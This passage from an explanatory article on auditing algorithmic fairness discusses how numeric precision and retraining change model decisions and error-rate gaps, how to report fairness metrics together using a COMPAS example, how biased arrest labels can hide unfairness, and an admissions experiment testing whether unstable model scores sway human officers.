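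The pattern doesn't hold at every threshold. A later analysis in the study adjusted the smaller language model's employment threshold to select a realistic share of people. FP8 then changed more than 13% of the decisions and lowered the equalized-odds gap from 7.4 to 4.6 points, well below the original sampling interval of 6.5 to 8.1. So even if a sampling interval excludes the limit, the result may not hold after a large change in configuration.

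Retraining the neural network with a new seed changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions on each task and moved gaps by up to 5.9 points. By comparison, changing only the arithmetic altered at most 31 of that network's decisions per task and moved gaps by up to 0.2 points. Retraining reversed 6 of the network's 60 verdicts, all from statistical tests for a difference or for equivalence, and changed no pass-or-fail verdicts.

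Run-to-run variance is therefore a much larger problem than rounding. But an auditor would expect to test a retrained model again, whereas a deployer can move an approved model to another chip or a lower-precision format without anyone repeating the audit. A company could also choose a configuration because it passes. To prevent this, *Same Model, Different People* proposes that the auditor list the permitted configurations before testing and report the range of results across them separately from the sampling interval.

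### What to report together

A single gap is easy to misread, whether it comes from comparing methods or from an audit. The table combines results for Cooper and colleagues' COMPAS logistic regressions, with error shares converted to rates. The figures after ± are approximate standard deviations of the gap across runs and test sets, calculated from the spread within each group.

| | Non-white | White | Gap (points) |
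|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| False positive rate | 29.0% | 20.5% | 8.5 (± 3) |
| False negative rate | 37.8% | 53.2% | −15.4 (± 5) |
| Total error | 33.3% | 33.2% | 0.1 (± 2) |
| Self-consistency below 0.75 | 23.2% | 22.1% | 1.1 |
| Abstentions | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The error rates show that the models treated the two groups differently, which a reader could miss by looking only at the last three rows. With the base rates, readers can see how total error can be equal when both error rates differ, and can convert rates into numbers of people. The standard deviations show that the two error-rate gaps are unlikely to come from an unusual run.

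Unstable predictions are about as common in both groups, so they don't explain the gaps. The abstention rates are zero because each model makes a prediction for everyone. The abstention row matters for a system that can decline to predict, because such a system could appear more accurate for one group just by abstaining on more of that group's difficult cases.

A report on an intervention needs to give the same figures for the models with and without it, including accuracy for each group. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a gap closed because predictions improved for one group or got worse for the other.

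All these figures can look perfect when the recorded labels are biased. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each of two groups reoffend. The police patrol Group A's neighborhoods more heavily and arrest 40 of its 50 reoffenders, but only 25 of the 50 in Group B. A model that predicts every arrest correctly has no recorded errors and no gap in error rates, and its predictions could be identical across training runs. But it flags 40 people in Group A and 25 in Group B, so it misses 20% of actual reoffenders in Group A and 50% in Group B.

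A model that identified every reoffender correctly would look worse. Its false positives would include 10 of the 60 people with no arrest in Group A (17%) and 25 of the 75 in Group B (33%). An intervention that closed this gap would make a perfect model less accurate. More runs or a larger test set would not reveal the problem, because the labels would still record arrests rather than reoffending. An auditor would need other evidence about how often people in each group reoffend.

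### Whether unstable scores change human decisions

Measures of arbitrariness usually assume that the model makes the decision. When an official makes the decision after seeing the model's score, a different score may not change the outcome. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

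They trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate. Each scored applicants from 1 to 10 according to their predicted chance of admission. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. In 45% of these cases the scores were one step apart, and in 28% they were three or more steps apart. For applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which was not statistically significant. The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, as it should have if officers were relying heavily on them.

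Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. The experiment rules out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. However, the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, so an increase of 0.42 percentage points would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a tenth, and an increase of one percentage point by about a quarter. The result therefore rules out a large effect on the number of people admitted, but not a meaningful effect on an individual applicant's chances.

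The experiment also can't show why the effect was small. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored modest differences. They were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cutoff. The two models were trained on data from different years, so their disagreement reflects changes in the applicants as well as random variation between training samples.

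The result does not show whether either model was fair. Both learned from past admissions decisions and could have reproduced any bias in them. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research at the same university in which removing race from the ranking models made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. Removing race also made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants.

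Scores can have more influence in other settings. If a lender automatically approves everyone above a threshold, reversing the prediction reverses the decision. Scores can also influence decisions that people make. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to give longer sentences and lower scores led them to give shorter ones, although judges were still lenient with young defendants who had high scores.
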